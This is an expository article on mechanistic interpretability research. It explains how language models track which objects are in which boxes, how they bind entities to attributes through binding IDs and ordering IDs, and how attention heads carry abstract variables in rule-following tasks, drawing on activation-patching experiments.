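The top row tests whether the patched heads pass on the object. The answer "cup" would indicate that they do, while "pot" would indicate that they pass on the position. Testing for the box label requires a different donor prompt, shown in the middle row. The query in that prompt is about Box Y, which isn't in the prompt's list, so the donor activations have no matching object or position to pass on. If the model answers "pot", the patched heads must have carried the label.

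Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each requirement within each group, on 1,000 examples. The object mask selected all 40 value fetchers. The position mask selected five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors. The structure readers did not respond strongly to any of the three requirements. When they patched the selected heads on 500 new examples, the value fetchers again mainly changed the object, while the detectors and transmitters mainly changed the position.

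The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalty for patching a head was only 0.01. A head was worth selecting even if it raised the target's logit by only about that much. The patching test on new examples is better evidence, since it measures whether the selected heads together change the answer.

### What kind of position

In the basic test, the two prompts line up token for token. In both, the third object has the same absolute index, distance from the question and place in the list, so the answer "cross" fits all three senses of position.

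Prakash and colleagues tried to separate them by altering the donor prompt. They patched the transmitters selected for position and measured how often the model gave the predicted object.

| Change to the donor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra words between an object and its box | 0.38 |
| Unrelated words before the list | 0.35 |
| Unrelated words after the list | 0.34 |
| Extra box at the end of the list | 0.31 |
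| Extra box at the start of the list | 0.25 |
| Three more box labels mentioned before the queried box | 0.20 |
| "is not in" instead of "is in" for the queried box | 0.18 |
| Queried box named before its object | 0.16 |
| Deliberately wrong target | 0.16 |

The second and third rows give the clearest result. Words added before the list shift every absolute index, and words added after it shift every distance from the question. In Prakash and colleagues' examples, the added phrase is slightly longer than one list item, so a signal based on index or distance should direct the later heads to the wrong item or near its edge. Yet both scores stay near the top of the table. Order in the list is therefore the best explanation, whereas the evidence from GPT-2 small fits distance and order equally well.

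The two rows with an extra box suggest that position is counted from the start. When the extra box came last, the predicted object had the same position counting from the start, and accuracy was 0.31. When the extra box came first, the target in the published example had the same position only when counting from the end, and accuracy was 0.25. The difference is modest, though, and mentioning other box labels before the queried one also disrupted the signal.

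Order alone can't explain the next two rows. Changing "is in" to "is not in" left the order intact, but accuracy fell almost to the level of the deliberately wrong target. Writing "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C" had the same effect, possibly because the label then comes before its object, so the model can't yet record at the label which object belongs to it. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the box-object pairs from the start of the text and also tracks what kind of pairing each one is. They say the signal needs more study.

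Even in the best case, patching the selected transmitters produced the predicted object in only 38% of prompts, though this is well above chance. The unpatched heads still carry information about the original question, which probably explains some of the failures. The model may also use more than position, since Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) later found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that position alone predicts answers poorly in long lists.

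### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues came to this circuit by asking why training a model on one subject can improve it on another. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with users, and Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the original weights. Prakash and colleagues trained the third, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic data without LoRA.

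They ran the 72 heads from Llama-7B in each version without changing the list.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Arithmetic training improved box tracking by 16 percentage points, and the same heads account for most of the result. Patching the selected heads in each model showed that they also keep their roles, with the value fetchers carrying the object and the detectors and transmitters carrying the position. The value fetchers were better at retrieving the right object in all three fine-tuned models. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B.

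The arithmetic models also use more heads. New searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each found 175. Prakash and colleagues describe these larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original, which is true of the position transmitters but less so of the value fetchers. Goat-7B keeps six of the seven position transmitters and FLoat-7B keeps all of them, but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers reappear in the same role in either model.

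Some of the gain may come from heads that were already useful in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads active in Llama-7B, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77 without any training. They suggest that Llama-7B contains heads that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, and that ablating them helps. With FLoat-7B's list of heads, Llama-7B's accuracy rose only to 0.69.

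### Patching from one model into another

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. It runs two models on the same prompt, instead of one model on two prompts, and copies a component's activation from one into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026), which uses the method to compare a base model with a specialised one, defines the patched run as

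$$\widetilde{M}_{\text{base}}(x) = M_{\text{base}}\big(x \mid z_c \leftarrow z_c(x \mid M_{\text{tuned}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the shared prompt and $z_c$ is the activation of component $c$. Since the prompt is fixed, any change in the answer comes from a difference between the models. The method needs the two models to encode information in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could have destroyed.

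Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. Copying only the position transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially, but by less.

The value fetcher result is the less informative of the two because these heads write the object that becomes the answer. Copying their output from Goat-7B therefore largely copies Goat-7B's answer and would restore performance even if every improvement had happened earlier in the circuit.

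Patching the transmitters replaces only their output, so Llama-7B's own value fetchers still have to use that output to retrieve the object. They retrieve it more often than they do with Llama-7B's own signal. The fine-tuned model therefore transmits a better position signal, and the base model can use it without any adjustment. This result doesn't show where the improvement originates, because the transmitters' output depends on everything Goat-7B computed before them. Better detectors, better MLPs or the additional heads in the larger circuit could all improve the signal.

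### The structure readers, and boxes whose contents change

The structure readers are the least understood part of the circuit. They respond to none of the three requirements, and the full model loses only eight points of accuracy without them. They might write a label that ties the object to its box, as research on binding IDs would suggest, but the requirements don't test for that.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues found the same four groups of heads in two other models, CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, and assigned a role to the structure readers. Their prompts add instructions after the opening list, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They traced one circuit for objects in the opening list and another for objects that arrive later. In CodeLlama-13B, the two circuits share many value fetchers and transmitters but few detectors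 and structure readers.

They then exchanged one group at a time between the circuits and measured how often the right objects were still among the model's top candidates. In CodeLlama-13B, the structure readers were the most interchangeable group, even though the two sets consist mostly of different heads acting at different tokens. Tang and colleagues conclude that both sets bind objects to boxes. The exchange is good evidence that the two sets do the same job, but it doesn't show what that job is.

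A second experiment is more specific, though it tests the activation at a token rather than the output of particular heads. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether an object is in a box, then erased the directions the probes used. Erasing them at the box label in the "Put" sentence, in a few early layers, often made the model leave out the new object while still naming the old one. The label, where the structure readers write, therefore holds some record of the pairing between the new object and its box.

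They also trained a mask over the principal components of the residual stream at the last token, rather than over heads, to find the directions that carry position. Directions selected for objects in the opening list worked just as well for objects that arrived later, and vice versa. The transmitters in the two circuits therefore seem to write position in the same form.

An object's position in the text doesn't change when an instruction removes it from a box, so position alone is not enough to track the removal. CodeLlama-13B handles this with a mark stored at the object's token in the "Remove" sentence. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box label didn't have this effect, even though probes decoded it more accurately there. So the mark the model uses applies to the object but not to a particular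 box.

This predicts that a model will wrongly drop an object when the text says to remove it from a box it isn't in. If the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 should change nothing, but CodeLlama-13B dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark in the best single layer brought the hat back in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively. Tang and colleagues also searched for the circuit that uses the mark to suppress the object, but did not find it in their first attempts.

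## Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Prakash and colleagues could not determine what the structure readers write at a box's letter. One candidate is a binding ID, a marker that a model gives to two things that belong together. The marker contains no information about what either thing is. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed binding IDs to explain how models answer questions about pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

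When a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the model has to represent the pairs as well as the four words, because the same words would appear if the two people had swapped countries. Feng and Steinhardt call this the binding problem, and they call the names entities and the countries attributes. The model's weights can hold the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in this text, so the model has to build it in its activations as it reads.

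A model could copy "Bob" onto the token "Thailand", so that a later head can find Bob's country by looking for his name. Or it could mark "Bob" and "Thailand" with one ID and "Alice" and "France" with another, then find the country with Bob's ID. A head attending to "Thailand" could pick up Bob's name in the first case and only an ID in the second.

### The hypothesis in symbols

Number the pairs from 0, so that Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. Let $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ be the activations at entity $e$ when it belongs to pair $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ the activations at attribute $a$. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that

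$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms depend only on the word, and the $b$ terms depend only on the pair. The values in the grid-walk model had the same form, with one part for the move and another for its index. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ can differ, but Bob and Thailand share an ID in the sense that the model treats these vectors as a match.

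The experiments replace or edit the residual stream at chosen tokens while keeping the original run's activations at the text's other tokens. They therefore test how the finished activations store the pairing, not how the model built those activations. Most used LLaMA-30B with two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token right after a name also holds binding information, so they edited it along with the name.

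### Replacing a country or a name

Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dave in the capital of Egypt. The experimenter replaces the activations at "France" with those at "Japan". If the model had stored the resident's name at each country, the new activations would contain "Carol", and a question about Alice would have no matching country. If it had stored only an ID for pair 0, the model would now answer that Alice lives in Tokyo.

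The results matched the second prediction. The model favoured the new country's capital when asked about the first name, and its answers about the second name did not change. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country of one pair, the model matched the new name to the new country. It spread its probability roughly evenly over the candidates when asked about the name they had removed. They call this property factorizability because each token's activations can be exchanged separately.

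The test can't show what the ID is based on, because "France" and "Japan" are both in the first pair of their texts and at the same token index. A model that paired words by token index would also pass.

### Moving tokens without changing their contents

LLaMA and Pythia models use rotary encodings, which makes it possible to change a token's apparent index separately from its activations. The attention score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

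$$(R_m W_Q x_m) \cdot (R_n W_K x_n)$$

where $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations for those positions. Replacing $R_n$ with the rotation for another position makes later tokens attend to $x_n$ as if it stood there, while $x_n$ itself stays the same.

Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names one token at a time until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the countries. If the model had paired names and countries by their index, either swap should have reversed the answers. Moving the names hardly changed the log probabilities of the answers. Moving the countries shifted them gradually, and whichever country appeared later gained probability regardless of which person the question was about.

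Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias, not as part of the binding. Rotary encodings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favour the later country for every question. They correct for it by subtracting each answer's median log probability across all questions before picking the highest. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't supply the pairing. With the correction, their accuracies measure whether the activations contain the pairing, but the uncorrected model may answer correctly less often.

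They also argue informally that, for two pairs, any model with factorizable and position-independent activations must use binding IDs. The argument leaves open how a model assigns an ID to each pair.

### Swapping only the IDs

The most direct test of the additive formula changes the ID and leaves the word alone. Nobody can observe $b_A(1)$ by itself, but the difference between two IDs is easy to estimate:

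$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0) = \Gamma_A(a,1) - \Gamma_A(a,0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt computed $\Delta_A(1)$ by averaging the activations at the second country over 500 texts and subtracting the average at the first. The countries varied from text to text, so their contributions should roughly cancel. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' IDs. The same procedure gives $\Delta_E(1)$ for the names.

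The table gives the share of answers that agree with the original text. With two candidates, guessing would score 0.5.

| Edit | IDs on Alice, France, Bob, Thailand | Alice's predicted country | Questions about the first name | Questions about the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 | France | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.01 |
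| Swap both | 1, 1, 0, 0 | France | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean the model answered almost every question with the other person's city. A model confused by the edit would score about 0.5. The last row is the strongest evidence, because two edits that each reverse the answers restore them when combined. If the edits worked by damaging the activations, two should do more damage than one. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00.

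LLaMA-65B also uses the edited pairing in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question adds facts about the residents of several cities, such as "The person living in Paris likes tan", and asks which colour someone likes. The model has to go from the person to the country, then to its capital, and finally to the colour. Without any edit, it scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two names. Swapping either kind of ID alone lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, while swapping both gave 0.71 and 0.77. With two candidates, reversing every answer would turn a score of 0.73 into 0.27, so the edit seems to have worked about as well as it could.

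### IDs that no pair had

Random vectors don't function as IDs, but many vectors other than the original ones do. Working with LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt first subtracted the difference between the two IDs from Bob and Thailand, giving them Alice's ID. Accuracy fell to chance because the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. They then gave each pair a new offset of the form

$$\eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2)$$

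where $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ come from texts with three pairs, and the same $\eta$ and $\nu$ apply to the pair's name and country.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two pairs' offsets were close together and recovered when they were far apart. This also held for negative values of $\eta$ and $\nu$ and for offsets well outside the region between the three original IDs. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous space in which distance determines how well the model can tell them apart.

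### Other tasks and models

To test whether models use the same IDs for different kinds of text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in three-pair versions of the capitals task and replaced them with differences estimated from other tasks. Chance accuracy is 0.33.

| Source of the IDs | Typical text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Names and countries, one pair per sentence | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | All the names first, then all the countries, then "respectively" | 0.87 |
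| FRUITS | Names and foods they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Shapes and their colours, with the attribute first | 0.71 |
| BIOS | Names and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |
| No replacement | – | 0.30 |

The PARALLEL result is the most informative. In that task, one sentence contains all the names and all the countries, and other words separate each name from its country, so an ID that meant "in the same sentence" or "so many tokens apart" should not have transferred. The two tasks are alike in pairing the second name with the second country.

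BIOS probably scores low because its attributes are descriptions about a sentence long, while the method reads and edits the ID at a single token. For this reason, Feng and Steinhardt did not expect the method to work for these attributes.

IDs also appeared in models of different sizes. In three-pair texts, the researchers rotated the IDs among the pairs and checked whether the models' answers changed to match. They did on most tasks, and more reliably in larger models of both the LLaMA and Pythia families. The researchers also swapped IDs in sentences that join three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Whichever two the question asked about, a single swap reduced accuracy to between 0.00 and 0.03, and a double swap restored it to at least 0.99. In each of these tests, the third term was the same in both sentences, so the model still had only two pairs to tell apart.

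### When the model stores the answer itself

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model does copy one item of a pair onto the other, a mechanism they call direct binding. The prompt lists multiple-choice options, such as "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", before a film review, and the model has to give the letter that matches the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this with the options first, so they used Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

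The donor prompt had the letters the other way round, with "A: Negative" first and "C: Positive" second. Feng and Steinhardt copied only the activations at the end of each line, on the last token of the option word and the white space after it. This almost completely switched the letters the model gave. A binding ID can't explain the switch, because it would be the same in both prompts, where the copied tokens are identical and "Negative" is the first option. The activations at the end of "Negative" must have contained the letter.

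The result shows that a model can store a pairing in more than one way. In this prompt, a head that attended to "Negative" could pass on "A" or "C", which is neither the attended word nor a position. The result comes from one model and one task, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning or the format was responsible.

### Ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt gave the first pair ID 0 and the second ID 1 in every text, and they estimated each ID by averaging over pairs in the same position. Their method therefore can't distinguish an arbitrary ID from a record of the pair's place in the list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a record directly. They call it an ordering ID and define it as the position of an entity or attribute in the text's order, whether or not the two are bound. Researchers who study how models answer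 questions about characters' beliefs have since adopted the term.

They used Prakash and colleagues' task with seven boxes, which begins with a list such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". From 1,000 texts, they took Llama 2 7B's activation at the box's letter in the final question, for example the "Z" in "Box Z contains the". They ran principal component analysis on these activations without giving it the order of the boxes. In layer 8, the first principal component ordered the activations by the queried box's place in the list, and activations for the same place clustered together. In the earliest and latest layers, activations for different places overlapped.

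To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues asked about the first box and pushed the activation at its letter along the direction in equal steps:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v)$$

$B$ projects the activation onto the two leading directions, $v$ is the size of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps (0 to 6), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For one text, the answers were as follows.

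| Steps along the direction | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The miss at three steps suggests that each place in the list corresponds to a range along the direction rather than a single point, so an edit can fall short of the next range or skip one. Over the whole dataset, however, three steps most often produced the fourth object, as intended. The same procedure worked on five other sets of sentences, about people selling, moving or pushing things.

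With $\alpha = 3$, the formula also multiplies the activation's existing component along these directions by four, even when the number of steps is zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the steps. A second version avoids this problem by adding only the average difference between, for example, fourth-box and first-box activations within the two directions. It gave similar results, which strengthens the conclusion.

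Dai and colleagues found the same kind of direction in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models, and in Float-7B, the arithmetic-trained model from Prakash and colleagues' study. They report that the same step size raises the logits of later objects about twice as much in Float-7B as in Llama 2 7B, and suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to order. However, they used a strength of 5 instead of 3 for Float-7B, which could account for much of the difference.

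### Token index is not order

Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position doesn't matter and the finding that a direction for order controls the answer can both be true, because the two papers use "position" for different things. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent index of "Alice" or "Bob" for later tokens. The activation at "Bob" stayed the same, including anything earlier layers had written there about Bob being the second person. If the ID encodes order in the list, it moves with the activation, so swapping the names' apparent positions shouldn't change the answers, and it didn't.

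Dai and colleagues ran three tests to separate order from index in the other direction, by keeping the order and changing the index.

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, with varying numbers of words. The activation's place along the direction correlated strongly with the box's order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
- They repeated one box statement several times, so that boxes with different ranks stood at the same index. A repeated box doesn't count as a new one, so its copies add tokens without changing the ranks of later boxes. The activations still lined up by rank.
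- They inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. If one step along the direction meant "a few tokens later", it should now have pointed to an "ah". The edits produced the second object, as before.

So the direction doesn't encode absolute index, and the interjections make it unlikely that it encodes distance in tokens. Prakash and colleagues' tests on position transmitters suggested the same.

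### Is a binding ID simply order in a list?

Dai and colleagues describe binding IDs and ordering IDs as interchangeable in texts where each entity has one attribute. Most of the evidence is consistent with a model assigning these IDs by order of mention, but "order" needs a more careful definition, and a model may be able to look up an answer even when the ID doesn't match the real order.

Some models seem to count statements rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, compared the states at the last token of the prompt for questions about different facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, when the question was about the person in Carol's place, the state resembled the typical state for the second fact more than that for the third in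 at least 96% of cases.

Zhou also averaged the change in that state when a question switches from one fact to another and added the result to questions about new lists with different names and contents. With four facts in the list, Qwen then answered with the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. When Zhou instead used the new list's own change of state, the rates were 92 to 97%. So in all three models, part of the record of order is the same across texts, but much of what changes the answer is specific to the list, especially in Llama.

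A single number is also not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses passages about where people come from and where they live now.

| | First relation: comes from | Second relation: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| First person: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

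In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at a city such as "Berlin" encodes both the person's rank and the relation's rank, and the four combinations form a grid in a plane. When the researchers moved a city's activation around this plane, the city's logit was highest while the activation stayed in its own cell. Disturbing the activations within the plane made the model less accurate, but a similar disturbance in a random plane had little effect. The researchers edited the attributes in the text itself, which the 2024 study had not examined.

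Models also seem to record order when there is nothing to bind. Dai and colleagues (2024) rewrote the box sentences so that objects and boxes appeared in the same order but had no relation, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The ranks of objects and boxes along the direction still correlated strongly, though slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, and models can use it for binding when they need to. However, Zhou found that vectors computed from a list of names without facts selected the intended answer in at most 3.9% of cases, so the order of names alone doesn't produce the signal that selects an answer.

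Texts in which one box holds several objects could in principle separate order from binding, because the fourth object might be in the second box. Dai and colleagues tried several such arrangements and found that an object and its own box tended to lie closer together along the direction than other object-box pairs. But later objects were always in later boxes, so a direction that encoded only approximate position in the text would produce much the same pattern.

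Feng and Steinhardt's double swap is better evidence that the ID is more than a record of order. After the swap, Alice and France have the second pair's ID although they come first in the text, and the model still gives Alice the right city. The made-up IDs also work, including some that don't correspond to any place in a list. To answer a question, the model seems to need only the name's ID to match the country's and differ from the others. On this reading, order determines which ID a pair receives, but the model finds the answer by matching IDs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the common finding as the model aligning the order of entities with the order of their attributes.

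Nobody has shown a model giving a pair an ID that the pair's order doesn't predict, so the distinction between binding IDs and ordering IDs is mostly about how the model uses the signal. The evidence is strongest for short lists. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs. The box texts have seven, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the signal for order becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

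### What this says about attention heads

Feng and Steinhardt intervene on activations at tokens, as do Dai and colleagues (2024). Neither study identifies a head that writes an ID, reads one or carries one to another token. Editing the residual stream at "Thailand" doesn't show which earlier head or MLP contributed the ID.

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain heads might compare binding IDs, because an attention score multiplies a query by a key, which is a natural way to measure how close two vectors are. Dai and colleagues say they did not find the mechanism that creates the ordering direction or the circuit that uses it.

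Even if such comparing heads exist, they might not pass on an ID. A head at the end of the prompt could match Bob's ID against the keys, attend to "Thailand" as a result, and copy only the country. The ID would then affect where the head attends, through its QK circuit, while its OV circuit moved information about the word. To pass on the ID, a head has to read it as part of a value. For example, a head could attend from the "Bob" in the question to the "Bob" in the text and copy his ID but not his name, which the later token already has.

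The position detectors in Llama-7B resemble this second kind of head. They act at the box's letter in the question, the same token whose activation Dai and colleagues edited, and most are in early or middle layers, near layer 8. Dai and colleagues may have found the summed output of such heads in Llama 2 7B, though nobody has tested this.

More direct evidence comes from small models. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on texts with two pairs. They patched its heads one at a time and found that two heads in the first layer pass the pair's position in the list to the question token.

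## Heads that write abstract variables in rule-following tasks

Li and Webb were following up a study of much larger models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two triples of unrelated tokens that follow a rule, then an unfinished triple to complete. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first. Under ABB, it repeats the second. An ABA prompt, with slashes for line breaks, looks like this:

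> iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^

The right answer is "ks", and under ABB it would be "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random and used each in only one triple, so a model can't rely on associations between particular tokens. Psychologists have used similar patterns to test whether seven-month-old infants learn rules. Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly.

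### One prompt in three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the task, one after another. In the example, they would work as follows.

| Heads | Layers | Where they act | Where they attend | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | second "iac", second "ptest" | first "iac", first "ptest" | the variable A |
| Symbolic induction heads | middle | final separator | second "iac", second "ptest" | the variable A |
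| Retrieval heads | late | final separator | "ks" | the token "ks" |

A symbol abstraction head finds its target by comparing tokens, so in an ABA triple where A is "iac", it attends from the second "iac" to the first. According to the hypothesis, the value it retrieves there encodes the position of "iac" in the triple, not the word itself. The output then means roughly "this token matches the first one", which is what the second A in ABA means. In the triple "ilege iac iac", the same head would attend from the last token to the middle one and write B.

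The symbolic induction heads act at the position where the model has to answer. They attend to the last token of each finished triple, collect the variable stored there, and predict that A comes next without specifying a word. The retrieval heads, the only ones that pass on the word they attend to, use this prediction as a query to find the word that fills the A role in the unfinished triple, and copy it.

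The last step works only if something at "ks" marks it as the A of its triple. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds this mark to the residual stream, much as it would add a binding ID, but they did not test this.

### Two prompts with the same answer

To find the heads, the researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts, a procedure they call causal mediation analysis. One pair isolates the variable:

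| | First triple | Second triple | Unfinished triple | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Donor (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The finished triples end with the same tokens in both prompts, and both answers are "ks". Suppose the experimenter replaces a head's output at the second "iac" and second "ptest" with its output from the donor. If the output contains only the word, the patch changes nothing. If it contains the variable, the original prompt now has B where it had A, and the model should answer "ixe". That answer is correct for neither prompt, so the design is as strong as the "cross" test for position in the box task.

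Patching at those tokens identifies symbol abstraction heads, and patching the same pair of prompts at the final separator identifies symbolic induction heads. For the retrieval heads, the donor prompt keeps the ABA rule and swaps only "ks" and "ixe" in the unfinished triple. In both prompts the variable is A and the answer is the first token of the triple, so only patching a head that passes on the word itself would change the answer to "ixe".

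The score is the change in a logit difference:

$$s = \big(\text{logit}_{\text{expected}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}\big)_{\text{patched}} - \big(\text{logit}_{\text{expected}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}\big)_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Yang and colleagues averaged each head's score over 100 prompts in each direction between the rules. They then shuffled the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times to see how large a score could arise by chance, and kept only heads scoring above a threshold that any head in the model would pass by chance less than 5% of the time.

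Patching the combined attention and MLP output of a whole layer produced effects in the predicted order. In early layers, the variable mattered at the end of each finished triple, and in middle layers it mattered at the final separator. In later layers, the word mattered at the final separator. A fairly small number of individual heads accounted for each stage.

Individual heads had modest effects. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored around 0.5, meaning that patching one multiplied the odds of the other answer by about 1.6. The strongest symbolic induction and retrieval heads scored around 1. Yang and colleagues report these scores but not how often patching a whole group made the model give the other answer.

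The attention patterns, averaged over 1,378 prompts for each rule, largely match the account. They were more focused in the second triple than in the first. But even at the predicted tokens, the average attention weight reached only about 0.2 to 0.3, so these heads also collect values from other tokens.

### How much of the word remains

The patching experiment shows that the heads in the first two groups send something besides the word, but it doesn't show whether they also send the word, because the relevant words are the same in both prompts. To find out, Yang and colleagues ran a representational similarity analysis, which compares a head's activations across many prompts. They built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token sometimes served as A and sometimes as B. A vector that encodes the variable should be similar in any two prompts that share a variable,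 whatever the tokens, while one that encodes the word should be similar when the tokens match. The table gives the correlation between each predicted pattern and the measured one.

| Heads and vectors | Variable pattern | Token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction, values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction, outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction, values | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction, outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
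| Retrieval, queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval, values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval, outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The switch from variable to word happens between the retrieval heads' queries and values, as the account predicts. But the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about the word, and Yang and colleagues say that neither these heads nor the symbolic induction heads represent only variables.

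Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the abstract variable from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts that shared no tokens with the training prompts. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. Some part of each output is therefore the same for any choice of tokens. As with the probe on Pythia-160M, this shows that the information is available, but later heads may not read it from the direction the probe found.

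Yang and colleagues ablated heads in order of their scores, one group at a time, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after they had removed almost every head. The model needs all three groups, but this result doesn't show whether they transmit a variable or a word.

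### Variable, rule or place in the triple

In these prompts, A is always the first token of its triple and B is always the second, so a vector that means "variable A" can't be distinguished from one that means "first in the triple". The value correlation of 0.67 fits both. This is consistent with the hypothesis that symbol abstraction heads build the variable from a token's place in its triple, but the "variable" may be no more than an order signal, similar to the one that position transmitters in Llama-7B send. Order within the triple also can't be distinguished from distance to its start, because every triple has the same layout.

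The signal from the symbolic induction heads could also be a label for the rule. Earlier research found heads that write "function vectors", which summarise the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the function vector score correlates with the symbolic induction score at 0.86, so these are largely the same heads. The patching experiment can't distinguish "the rule is ABA" from "A comes next", because both lead to the same answer at the final separator.

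Scores for symbolic induction heads have a correlation of only 0.11 with the usual measure of ordinary induction heads. The two types also seem to differ in how they select where to attend. A direct analogue of an ordinary induction head would attend to a position that followed the same variable, instead of the same token. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-token rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC), where a token's position in the example doesn't determine the variable before it. The queries and keys matched the pattern for position within the example (0.63 and 0.73) much better than the pattern for the previous variable (0.33 and 0.29). Yang and colleagues did not use the four-token rules to test what information the heads pass on.

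### Other models and analogies

With ten examples in the prompt, nine of the 13 models that Yang and colleagues tested solved the task almost perfectly. These nine, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, had significant heads in all three groups. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but they had heads that passed the tests for the other two groups. If symbolic induction heads depend on variables that symbol abstraction heads write, it is unclear what the induction heads read in GPT-2.

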